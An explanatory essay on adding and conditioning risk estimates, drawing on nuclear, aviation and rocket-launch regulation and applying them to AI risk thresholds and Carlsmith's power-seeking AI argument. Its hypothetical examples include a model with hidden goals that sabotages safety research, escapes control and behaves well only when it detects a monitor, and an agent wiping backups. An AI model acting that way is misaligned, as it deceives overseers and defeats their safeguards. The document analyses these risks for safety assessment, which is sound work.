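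The IAEA still finds it generally acceptable to add a mean and a cautious figure, as long as the analysts understand and document what the result means. The 5.2% total shows that the listed risk is below a limit of 6%, because the mean must be lower than 5.2%, but it doesn't show that the risk is above a limit of 4%. The developer would have to refine the estimate for D before concluding that. US nuclear regulation takes the same approach. The NRC's *NUREG 1855 training course*, which covers the guidance by Drouin and colleagues and related reports from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), tells decision makers to find out whether uncertainty could push a result past the acceptance guideline. If so, they should ask what causes the uncertainty and whether anyone can fix it.

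### Why five "low" ratings may not make a low total

Suppose again that "low" means under 2% a year and "moderate" means 2% to 10%. All five corrected estimates are low, but their sum of 2.5% is moderate. Five estimates of 0.3% would also be low, but so would their sum of 1.5%. Both cases combine five ratings of "low", so no rule that uses only the ratings can give the right answer in both.

Official scales with careful definitions have the same weakness. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses "extremely remote" for failures with a probability between about one in ten million and one in a billion per flight hour. The probabilities of ten such failures add up to between one in a hundred million and one in a million, so together they may be "extremely remote" or "remote", the next category up.

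Many organisations plot such ratings on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with cells coloured by priority. The categories can put risks in the wrong order. A 1.9% chance of losing $900 million has an expected cost of about $17 million, while a 2.1% chance of losing $110 million has an expected cost of about $2.3 million. If one severity category covers $100 million to $1 billion and the boundary between two likelihood categories is at 2%, both risks get the same severity rating, but the one with the lower expected cost gets a higher likelihood rating and so a higher priority. A matrix also doesn't show the total risk, so splitting a "moderate" scenario into two "low" ones makes the whole chart look safer.

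### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Regulators can also run the sum backwards, starting from an acceptable total and asking how much each scenario may contribute. The best-known case is the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. The FAA traces it to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
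2. About a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Such faults should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours.
3. The authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible failure conditions that would be catastrophic.
4. An equal share for each is one in a billion per flight hour.

The British authority originally set only one limit, of one in ten million, on the total probability of all catastrophic failures. It added the last two steps after finding that analysing every hazard to check the total was laborious and somewhat impractical. An engineer working on the rudder can check a single failure against the limit of one in a billion without waiting for colleagues to analyse the brakes.

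The drawback is that nobody adds up the total any more. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the original total. So would one with 100 conditions at three in a billion, a probability that may count as "on the order of" one in a billion under the FAA's guidance.

Besides the arithmetic, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough for it to pass. The FAA also says that the figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Decades of flying can support an allocation that started from rough assumptions, but AI developers who borrow the arithmetic can't rely on that record.

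### Nuclear limits on the whole plant

Nuclear regulators set limits on total risk. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the UK treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, UK operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

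Many regulators also limit how often a reactor's core may be damaged, and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year is a common benchmark. The Reactor Safety Study's figure of 1 in 20,000 would meet it. Core damage is an intermediate stage of an accident, so this benchmark doesn't directly limit deaths. But it is easier to check than a limit on deaths, because the analyst doesn't need to work out where the wind would carry the radiation.

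Applying a limit to total risk requires calculating the total. The IAEA's safety standards call for a PSA (its name for PRA) that covers all the hazards and all the plant's operating modes, including shutdown. The PSA can omit some of these if the limit has a narrower scope, or if the operator can show in another way that the missing parts don't threaten compliance. Calculating the total takes far more work than checking one failure at a time, and it brings in all the difficulties of adding cautious figures to best estimates.

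A regulator can also set a different limit for each level of severity. The IAEA reproduces a 1967 proposal by Farmer that drew a line on a chart of accident frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine released, with a lower permitted frequency for larger releases. A hundred accident sequences just below the line all pass if the regulator checks each one separately, but they count together if the regulator checks Kaplan and Garrick's cumulative curve instead.

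### Rocket launches: from separate limits to a shared one

US rules for rocket launches have used both kinds of limit. The FAA used to allow 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects. A launch could therefore fail even if its total risk was lower than that of a launch that passed. For example, a launch with 40 expected casualties per million from blast and 5 from each of the other hazards would fail with a total of 50, while one with 30 from each hazard would pass with a total of 90.

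In its *Waiver to Space Exploration Technologies Corporation of Acceptable Risk Limit for Launch* (2013), the FAA waived the blast limit for SpaceX but capped the three hazards together at 100 per million. In *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), it made the combined limit the general rule, following the US Air Force, which had changed its own limits after more than 5,000 launches. The eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the current text of the regulation, still combines the three hazards. Because the limit is on expected casualties, the FAA can add the expected casualties from each hazard without determining whether one explosion would cause all three.

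The rule also led to an argument about precision. The FAA wrote the limit as 1 × 10⁻⁴, with one significant figure, so a calculated 149 per million rounds down to 100 and passes. The company ACTA objected that this raised the limit by half. The FAA replied that launch estimates are not accurate enough for the difference to mean anything. For the Delta II rocket, which had failed 9 times in 227 launches, valid methods gave failure probabilities from under 2% to over 4%. The FAA is right about the estimates, but ACTA's objection still holds, because uncertainty is a reason to round results but doesn't by itself justify rounding them in operators' favor.

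The same 2016 rule set separate limits of 100 per million for launch and for return from orbit, so the total risk allowed depends on how a flight is divided. SpaceX's early Starship flights fell just short of orbit, so the FAA counted each as one suborbital flight with one limit. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), SpaceX asked the FAA to judge launch and return separately, and the FAA agreed. This doubled the permitted total to 200 per million, with each phase limited to 100.

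The FAA had a good reason for this: a Starship that failed in orbit might come down almost anywhere, at a risk 40 to 50 times the normal limit, while the near-orbital path kept the debris over the Indian Ocean. Applying the single limit strictly would have penalised SpaceX for choosing the safer path. But the number of limits depended on how the FAA classified the flight, and the FAA had to examine the physical risk to decide whether doubling the total was acceptable.

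### Per-scenario limits and the splitting problem

If the invented developer's safety policy allows each scenario a risk of up to 1% a year, all five pass, although their total is close to 2.5%. If the limit was meant to keep the overall chance of severe harm to 1% a year, it has failed even though no team made a mistake.

The test also depends on how finely the list is divided. Suppose the estimate for major cyberattacks rises to 1.6%, which exceeds the limit. If the developer replaces that row with "attacks on energy and transport" and "attacks on everything else", at 0.8% each, both pass, although the total risk has not changed. This can happen unintentionally, because a team that studies cyberattacks in more depth will naturally list more kinds of them, which makes the test easier to pass. With SaferAI's 560 combinations of actor, target and method, a limit of 1% for each would rule out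 almost nothing.

Koessler and colleagues generalize from the rocket rules that a risk limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. If a scenario is divided into two, its limit has to be divided between them.

Dividing a total of 1% equally among the rows doesn't achieve this. With five rows, each gets 0.2%, and only the pathogen scenario passes. If the developer then splits the cyber row in two, each of the six rows gets 0.167%, so the total share for cyberattacks rises to 0.333% and the other four rows each get less. The shares have to be assigned to fixed categories of harm before the teams write detailed scenarios.

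### Several models, developers and years

A developer can split risk among models as easily as among scenarios. Suppose it releases five models, each of which adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk compared with the one before. Every release stays within a 1% limit on added risk, but together they add 2.5 points. Koessler and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems already in use and, if so, whether to count the developer's own. Comparing every release with a world that has none of the developer's models would prevent this splitting.

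The same bounds on the total apply to several developers. If ten developers each run a 1% risk, the chance that at least one of them contributes to a severe harm is between 1% and 10%, and is 9.6% if the risks are independent. The lower end is plausible because one group of attackers might use several companies' models in the same attack, which all those companies would count in their own estimates. Adding the estimates also requires a shared definition of severe harm. The IAEA describes a similar difficulty at nuclear sites, where "damage" can mean different things for a reactor and a pool of spent fuel.

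If the baseline includes competitors, each company can claim to add almost no risk by assuming that rivals will soon release equally dangerous models. Koessler and colleagues warn that all the companies might then behave recklessly, partly because each expects the others to.

Risk also accumulates over time. A risk of 1% a year comes to 26% over 30 years if the years are independent. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches the business year, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. An attack that a model helps to start this year could fall outside every yearly assessment of that model, unless the developer counts the harm in the year the model helped.

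Suppose a government applies the aviation calculation to AI and wants to keep the yearly chance of severe harm below 1%. If there are ten developers with three models each and five scenarios per model, dividing that 1% equally gives each of the 150 scenarios a limit of about 0.007%. No current method can tell 0.007% from 0.07% for a pathogen attack, so no one could check whether a model met such a precise limit.

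### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, address this difficulty by distinguishing a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. A capability threshold works much like a limit on core damage. It applies earlier in the chain of events, where tests can give a more reliable answer.

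They see several advantages in risk thresholds. Companies that measure cyber and biological risks in the same units can set equally strict limits for both, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately may allow far more risk in one field than in another. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk was found is acceptable.

The main argument against a strict limit is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the subjective steps in the calculation make that easy. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. They would give the thresholds more weight if the estimates improved, and they think regulators are the most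 legitimate bodies to set them.

Risk limits in other industries give little guidance on how high to set one for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. The limits may differ partly because they cover different things. The UK limit is for transporting dangerous substances, while the Swiss one is for fixed installations and tunnels.

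Under the EU's AI Act, the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must both be acceptable for AI systems classed as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine. The Act gives no numbers for either limit, but a provider can't comply by only checking hazards one at a time.

Later work has not settled how to set the limits. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list choosing risk criteria and deciding whether to accept a risk among the unresolved problems. They find that emerging safety practices for the most capable AI often depart from established risk management, and they deliberately propose no solutions.

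### Fixed shares or a common budget?

Suppose the invented developer does adopt a 1% limit on the total. It could divide the limit equally or in proportion to the present estimates:

| Scenario | Estimate | Equal share | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pathogen attack | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| B. Major cyberattack | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.40% |
| C. Sabotage of safety research | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.20% |
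| D. Model outside control | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| E. Other harm after weight theft | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.20% |

With fixed shares, each team can work towards its own target without waiting for the others, as aircraft engineers do. No team can use up the whole risk budget and leave the work of reducing risk to others. A regulator can also check one row without redoing the entire assessment.

However, the shares do not reflect the cost of reducing each risk. Suppose cutting the pathogen risk from 0.2% to 0.08% would cost $50 million, while cutting the cyber risk by a further 0.12 percentage points would cost $5 million. If only the total risk were limited, the developer could leave the pathogen risk at 0.2%, cut the cyber risk instead and reach the same total for $45 million less.

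That trade is reasonable only if the two harms are about equally bad. A pathogen attack might kill a thousand times as many people as a cyberattack, but a limit on the chance of "at least one severe harm" counts them equally. The developer could let teams trade expected deaths instead of percentage points, or keep a fixed cap on the pathogen row and a common budget for the others. Proportional shares create a different problem because they give teams with higher estimates higher limits, and so a reason to keep their estimates high.

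A common budget with a few fixed caps seems better for AI, mainly because nobody yet knows how many scenarios there are. Aviation could assume 100 catastrophic failure conditions because engineers had long experience of what goes wrong in aircraft. If an AI developer divides the full 1% among five known scenarios, nothing is left for a sixth. The developer could reserve 0.2 percentage points for unlisted harms and divide the remaining 0.8, but the share for each added scenario would still have to come from the reserve or from another team.

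## Conditioning scenarios on shared causes and on one another

The invented developer's total is between 1.0% and 2.5%, depending on how the scenarios are connected. Sabotage of safety research (C) and a model outside its developer's control (D) are connected because a model that secretly pursues harmful goals might both sabotage the research and escape control. The hidden goals would then be a common cause, a single condition that makes several scenarios more likely.

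Suppose the developer puts the chance that its model has hidden harmful goals (H) at 1%. With such goals, the chance of severe sabotage during the year is 30%, and without them it is 0.2%. For a model outside control, the figures are 25% and 0.05%. Suppose also that hidden goals are the only link, so that C and D are independent once we know whether the model has them. The rule of total probability then gives:

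- P(C) = 1% × 30% + 99% × 0.2% = 0.498%
- P(D) = 1% × 25% + 99% × 0.05% = 0.2995%
- P(C and D) = 1% × 30% × 25% + 99% × 0.2% × 0.05% = 0.075%

The single estimates are still 0.5% and 0.3% after rounding, so neither team would notice anything odd in its own row. The joint picture is very different:

| | C and D independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both in one year | 0.0015% | 0.075% |
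| At least one of the two | 0.80% | 0.72% |
| D, given that C has happened | 0.3% | 15% |

The chance of both is about 50 times higher. The chance of at least one is slightly lower, because the two harms now occur in the same year more often. If the other three scenarios stay independent, the chance of at least one of the five falls from 2.48% to 2.40%.

The common cause lowers the total a little, but it does not make the developer safer if the two harms together are worse than the sum of each alone. Suppose sabotage or an escape would cost $10 billion by itself, but both together would cost $100 billion because the sabotaged research included the tools for finding an escaped model. The expected cost is then $81 million a year if the scenarios are independent and $140 million with the common cause.

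The common cause also affects which safeguards are worth having. If the developer could reliably find and remove hidden goals, C would fall to 0.2% and D to 0.05%, reducing their sum from 0.8% to 0.25%. A filter that blocked every act of sabotage would cut C from 0.5% to zero but leave D at 0.3%. If sabotage itself made escape easier, say by disabling the alarms, blocking it would lower D as well. Either a common cause or a direct effect of sabotage on escape could produce the 15% in the table, so the developer needs to know what causes the correlation as well as how large it is.

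Scenarios can share a safeguard as well as a cause. If the cyber, sabotage and loss-of-control teams all assume that the same monitoring system blocks 90% of attempts, a fault that disables it raises all three risks tenfold in the same year. The pathways in Anthropic's risk reports also share mitigations. Hidden goals make this problem worse, because a model that has them may behave well whenever it detects the monitor. The 90% figure would then come from tests on models that weren't trying to evade the monitor.

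### Two computers with the same fault

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch on June 4, 1996. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the loss to a leftover piece of code that set off a cascade of failures. The rocket had a main unit and a backup for measuring its position and movement, and both ran the same software, reused from Ariane 4. One routine, which had no use after lift-off, converted a figure for horizontal speed into a format too small for the faster Ariane 5. The backup shut down, and the main unit shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. The flight computer then treated an error message as flight data and swivelled the engines hard to one side.

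A second unit protects well against random hardware failures. If each unit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a failure per flight, both would fail once in a million flights. But the second unit gave no protection against the software fault, because the conditions that stopped one unit were certain to stop the other. A developer that uses one copy of an AI model to check another copy's work has a similar problem.

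### Putting dependence into the numbers

Fault trees handle known common causes by including them as separate events. Suppose that, in the database example, each backup copy has a 10% chance of being unusable, and 2 percentage points of that come from the agent wiping both copies with the same credentials. The analyst puts "agent wipes both" in the tree once and leaves about 8% for each copy's separate failures. The chance of losing both is then roughly 2% + 8% × 8% = 2.6%, compared with 1% if the copies failed independently. Naming the cause also helps the analyst find a fix, such as giving the copies different credentials.

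Nobody can name every common cause, so analysts also use the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the similar components at once. If each component fails with probability q, the chance that two fail together is approximately:

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Analysts without better data often start with a β of about 10%. For the backup copies, this gives 1% + 0.81%, or 1.8%, nearly double the figure under independence. For two better copies that each fail only 1% of the time, independence gives 0.01% and the model gives 0.108%, about eleven times as much. A third copy would cut the independent figure to 0.0001%, but the model would still give 0.1%. Adding similar safeguards therefore helps much less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. The model overstates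 the risk when a common cause disables only some of the components, and engineers have more elaborate versions for those cases. Its main weakness for AI is the lack of a failure record from which to estimate β.

Human errors depend on one another as well. The Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction (THERP), which Sandia Laboratories developed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, asks the analyst to choose one of five levels of dependence between two tasks. Each level has a formula for the chance that a person fails at the second task after a failure at the first, where N is the chance of failing at the second task alone. Suppose two reviewers check a model's safety tests before release, and each misses a serious flaw 1% of the time:

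| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer misses it if the first has | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

Even at low dependence, the second reviewer's chance of failing is at least 5%, however careful that reviewer is. The analyst picks the level by asking, for example, whether the same people do both tasks, close together in time, with the same information. Two reviewers who both rely on a summary that the model wrote would probably deserve "high". The levels are coarse, and analysts using THERP often reach different results, but choosing a level at least forces them to reject "zero" explicitly. The same scale can describe scenarios. In the hidden-goals example, the chance of D rises from 0.3% to 15% once C has happened, which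 is almost exactly what the formula for moderate dependence gives.

A Bayesian network is a more general tool, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a table of conditional probabilities. The hidden-goals example is a small one, with arrows from H to C and from H to D. Jackson and colleagues see two main advantages for AI risk. The network shows explicitly which events depend on which, and modellers can update it with new evidence from capability tests, red-team exercises or incidents. Simpler models, including some used for cyber risk, often treat the variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

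Networks also reduce the number of probabilities a modeller has to estimate. For 20 yes-or-no events with at most two direct causes each, the modeller needs at most 80 probabilities, instead of one for nearly every combination of events. But a single event with ten direct causes needs 1,024, unless the modeller uses a shortcut such as the noisy-OR formula. Jackson and colleagues list the number of probabilities as a limit of the method, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated ones from experts. Leaving out an arrow also assumes that one event does not directly affect another, and a reader may not notice that assumption.

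Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend copulas as well as Bayesian networks, and note that published AI risk estimates tend to leave out dependencies. A copula is a function that joins several separate probability distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them. It suits quantities such as damage in dollars or an uncertain yearly frequency. For example, an analyst adding five teams' uncertain estimates can use a copula to represent any degree of dependence among their errors, from unrelated errors to errors that all coincide.

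The choice of copula matters most for rare events, where there is the least data to guide it. The widely used Gaussian copula takes its pattern of dependence from the bell curve, and it would need a correlation of about 0.7 to reproduce the 15% chance of D given C. If the correlation stays the same and the events become rarer, the conditional chance shrinks towards zero, but hidden goals could well link the rarest harms most strongly. The developer also can't use a copula to predict what would happen if it removed the hidden goals, because a copula describes a correlation without giving its cause. For a handful of AI scenarios with one or two suspected common causes, a small network seems better.

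### Checks on conditional estimates

Conditional estimates give the developer more ways to find contradictions. Suppose the sabotage team stands by its 0.5% and also says that a model with hidden goals would have a 30% chance of committing sabotage. By the rule of total probability, the chance of hidden goals can be no more than 0.5% / 30%, or about 1.7%. If the team that studies the model's internal workings puts that chance at 3%, the two teams disagree, even though their headline figures are for different risks.

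Bayes' rule allows a check in the opposite direction:

P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) / P(C)

The original figures give a 60% probability of hidden goals if sabotage is discovered (30% × 1% / 0.498%). The developer can also ask the sabotage team to estimate this probability. People who haven't done the calculation may well say 20%, in which case at least one of the four numbers has to change.

The rule also connects the scenarios to each other, because P(D | C) × P(C) and P(C | D) × P(D) both equal the chance of C and D together. Here the two products are 15% × 0.5% and 25% × 0.3%, which both equal 0.075%. If the loss-of-control team thought that only 5% of escapes would come in the same year as sabotage, its figures would give a joint chance of 0.015%, a fifth of the sabotage team's 0.075%.

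New evidence provides another test. Suppose an audit raises an alarm for 50% of models with hidden goals and 10% of models without them. If it raises one for the developer's model, the chance of hidden goals goes from 1% to 4.8%:

50% × 1% / (50% × 1% + 10% × 99%) = 4.8%

C should then rise to 1.6% and D to 1.2%. If the developer's next report raises C and leaves D at 0.3%, the teams have not applied the evidence consistently. An outsider can check for this by working out the chance of hidden goals that each row implies:

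P(H) = (P(C) − P(C | not H)) / (P(C | H) − P(C | not H))

The new figure for C implies 4.8%, while the old figure for D still implies 1%. There may be a good explanation, such as a new safeguard against escape, but the report should include it. The test requires the conditional estimates, which developers seldom publish.

A developer's estimates after each possible audit result, weighted by the chance of that result, must also average to its current estimate. The alarm has a 10.4% chance of sounding. C would be 1.63% if it did and 0.37% if it didn't, and the weighted average is 0.498%, as before. A developer that expects its estimate to be lower after the audit, whatever the result, should lower it now.

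The Forecasting Research Institute applied this kind of conditioning to AI risk in its 2024 work on "conditional trees". It interviewed experts about nearer-term events that would change their forecasts of an AI catastrophe, then arranged the most informative events as branching questions, in effect a simplified Bayesian network. Each question has one forecast of the catastrophe if the event happens and another if it doesn't. A question is good if its answer would change the forecast a lot and isn't already almost certain. By that standard the audit is moderately useful, since it would more than triple the estimate for C about one time in ten.

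Such trees let forecasters learn something about the risk of a catastrophe before the outcome is known. The Institute measured how informative its questions were by how much forecasters said they would update. People often misjudge this in advance, so the measure is weaker than a record of how they did update.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The same conditional reasoning can estimate the probability of one large catastrophe through a long chain of steps. The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first appeared in 2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asks whether AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or hacking, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He splits the argument into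 six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers let it publish their figures. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked the same questions of 21 superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The table shows the original figures from Carlsmith, those from reviewers Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo, and the superforecasters' medians.

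| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 30% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
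| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.4%** | **44%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate given** | **5%** | **0.4%** | **65%** | **1%** |

Carlsmith urged readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. Low and high guesses for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1% to 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%. The twelve reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%, with seven below 5% and five above.

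The last two rows of the table differ for both Kokotajlo and the superforecasters, but this isn't necessarily incoherent. The six premises describe one route to catastrophe, and Kokotajlo's other 21 percentage points could come from other routes or from distrust of the multiplication. The superforecasters' figures are medians, and the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. According to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the survey also asked them whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from their direct estimate, since the long chain might bias the result downwards.

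Carlsmith tried to guard against this bias by restating the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, but this agreement is weak support because Carlsmith had tried to make the two versions consistent. They still conflict slightly. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the six-premise version can't be more probable, yet before rounding it comes to 5.1% and the three-premise version to 4.6%. Raising the 20% to 23% would fix this. The half-point gap is trivial next to Carlsmith's own range of uncertainty, but the same check takes only a minute and would reveal a large contradiction just as easily.

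### The multiple-stage criticism

Critics call the supposed error in long chains the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes it as listing stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them into a small number, which can be done for almost any outcome, including ones that go on to happen. The standard example is from 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver named six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%.

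Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes the original diagnosis, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attributes the fallacy to three habits. People don't update far enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened, and they overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a longer list of stages lowers the final probability almost automatically.

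Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people lean towards 50% at every stage, n stages give about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format. Soares's own three-stage estimate was 77%, but his quick guesses for the six stages came to 69%.

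Failing to update is the same mistake as ignoring a common cause, and the resulting error can be large. Of the reviewers, Kokotajlo gives all six premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith does, and Garfinkel gives each the same probability or a lower one. This suggests that a general view of AI or society influences all the answers. A reader who thinks Kokotajlo and Garfinkel are equally likely to be right should average their probabilities that all six premises are true, 44% and 0.4%, to get 22%. Averaging their answers premise by premise and then multiplying gives only 7.7%.

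The second method is wrong because it keeps giving the two reviewers equal weight. Kokotajlo thought the first three premises were much more likely than Garfinkel did, so if they turn out true, the reader should give Kokotajlo about 94% of the weight. That raises the probability of the fourth premise from 70% to 87%. Soares makes the more general point that whatever caused the early stages probably makes the later ones more likely too.

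Carlsmith accepted part of this in replies that Soares published alongside the comments. Carlsmith was already thinking of raising the probability of the fifth premise, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI may be close to one where humans lose power altogether. But Carlsmith maintained that some claims do need many things to go right, and that multiplying probabilities is the correct way to assess them. An example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Where a hidden factor links the stages, Carlsmith would make that factor a separate premise, just as a fault tree treats a shared cause as a separate event.

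Kaufman defends the method more broadly, saying that businesses estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates at each step, and that this works much better than guessing the final rate. But businesses can measure those rates from past customers, and there are no past AI takeovers from which to measure the equivalent rates. Kaufman also thought two failed examples couldn't show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

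The bias can also raise an estimate of catastrophe. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that survival probably doesn't require all three. Each side's chain leaves out other routes to its outcome, so the outcome with the longer list of conditions tends to look less likely.

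A more recent exchange shows how hard the dispute is to settle. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or lost control from misaligned AI, based on five ways of avoiding it with chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%. The blogger noted that each chance was conditional on the earlier ways having failed. Harms, a researcher at the same institute as Soares, replied that saying so doesn't ensure that one has updated far enough. Harms also showed how a figure can mislead in a long chain. A 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in any one year sounds optimistic, but it implies a 63% chance of extinction over a hundred years.

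The criticism is a reason to put little trust in the product of the stage probabilities until someone has compared it with a direct estimate, a shorter chain and a chain for the opposite outcome, though it doesn't show that 5% was too low. When these estimates differ by a factor of ten, the developer should look for a common cause that the stages left out.

### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

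A very low estimate has another weakness, which Ord and colleagues set out with the rule of total probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a developer's safety argument puts that probability at 0.001% a year. If the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the risk would be 10% in that case, this possibility alone contributes 0.1%. The overall estimate can't be lower than that, which is a hundred times the reported figure, however much the developer refines the calculation within the argument. The same correction barely changes an estimate of 5%. Ord and colleagues give an example that starts at one in a billion. With a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and a one in a thousand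 chance of catastrophe if there is one, the estimate rises to about one in a million.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading journals do, they would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Even in hospitals, where lives depend on correct doses, staff get doses wrong roughly 1% to 2% of the time.

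Ord and colleagues sort the possible errors into theory, model and calculation. Their example of a model error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They made this error even though they understood the theory and the stakes were obviously high.

Their main case is the argument that particle colliders will not destroy the Earth. An influential safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven put the chance of a disaster from an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the analysis. It had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety,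 but nobody could have observed anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected figure was even lower, below one in a trillion. The conclusion held although the argument was flawed, so finding an argument unsound doesn't make the disaster likely.

P(X | not A) is therefore the hard number to choose. A reasonable choice is the risk one would have estimated without the argument. If the invented developer's biologists argue that a new filter cuts the pathogen risk from 0.2% to 0.001%, and the argument has a 1% chance of being worthless, the second term is 1% × 0.2% = 0.002%. The corrected risk is 0.003%, three times the claimed figure but still a large improvement. The floor of 0.1% applies only where there was already good reason to fear a 10% risk. That could be true for some AI safety arguments, such as an argument that a highly capable model that might have hidden goals can be contained.

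Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument could lower an estimate as well as raise it, but note that when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. They also deny that the problem is hopeless, because a second, independent argument covers some of the cases where the first fails. For example, a later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate quickly, that even if some were stable, they would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain old stars.

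Independence matters here as much as it did for the backup copies. Two safety arguments that each have a 1% chance of a fatal flaw would both fail only 0.01% of the time if they were independent. If 10% of each argument's chance of failure came from shared causes (a beta factor of 10%), they would both fail about 0.11% of the time. Two arguments that rely on the same test of the same model may share far more than a tenth of their possible flaws.

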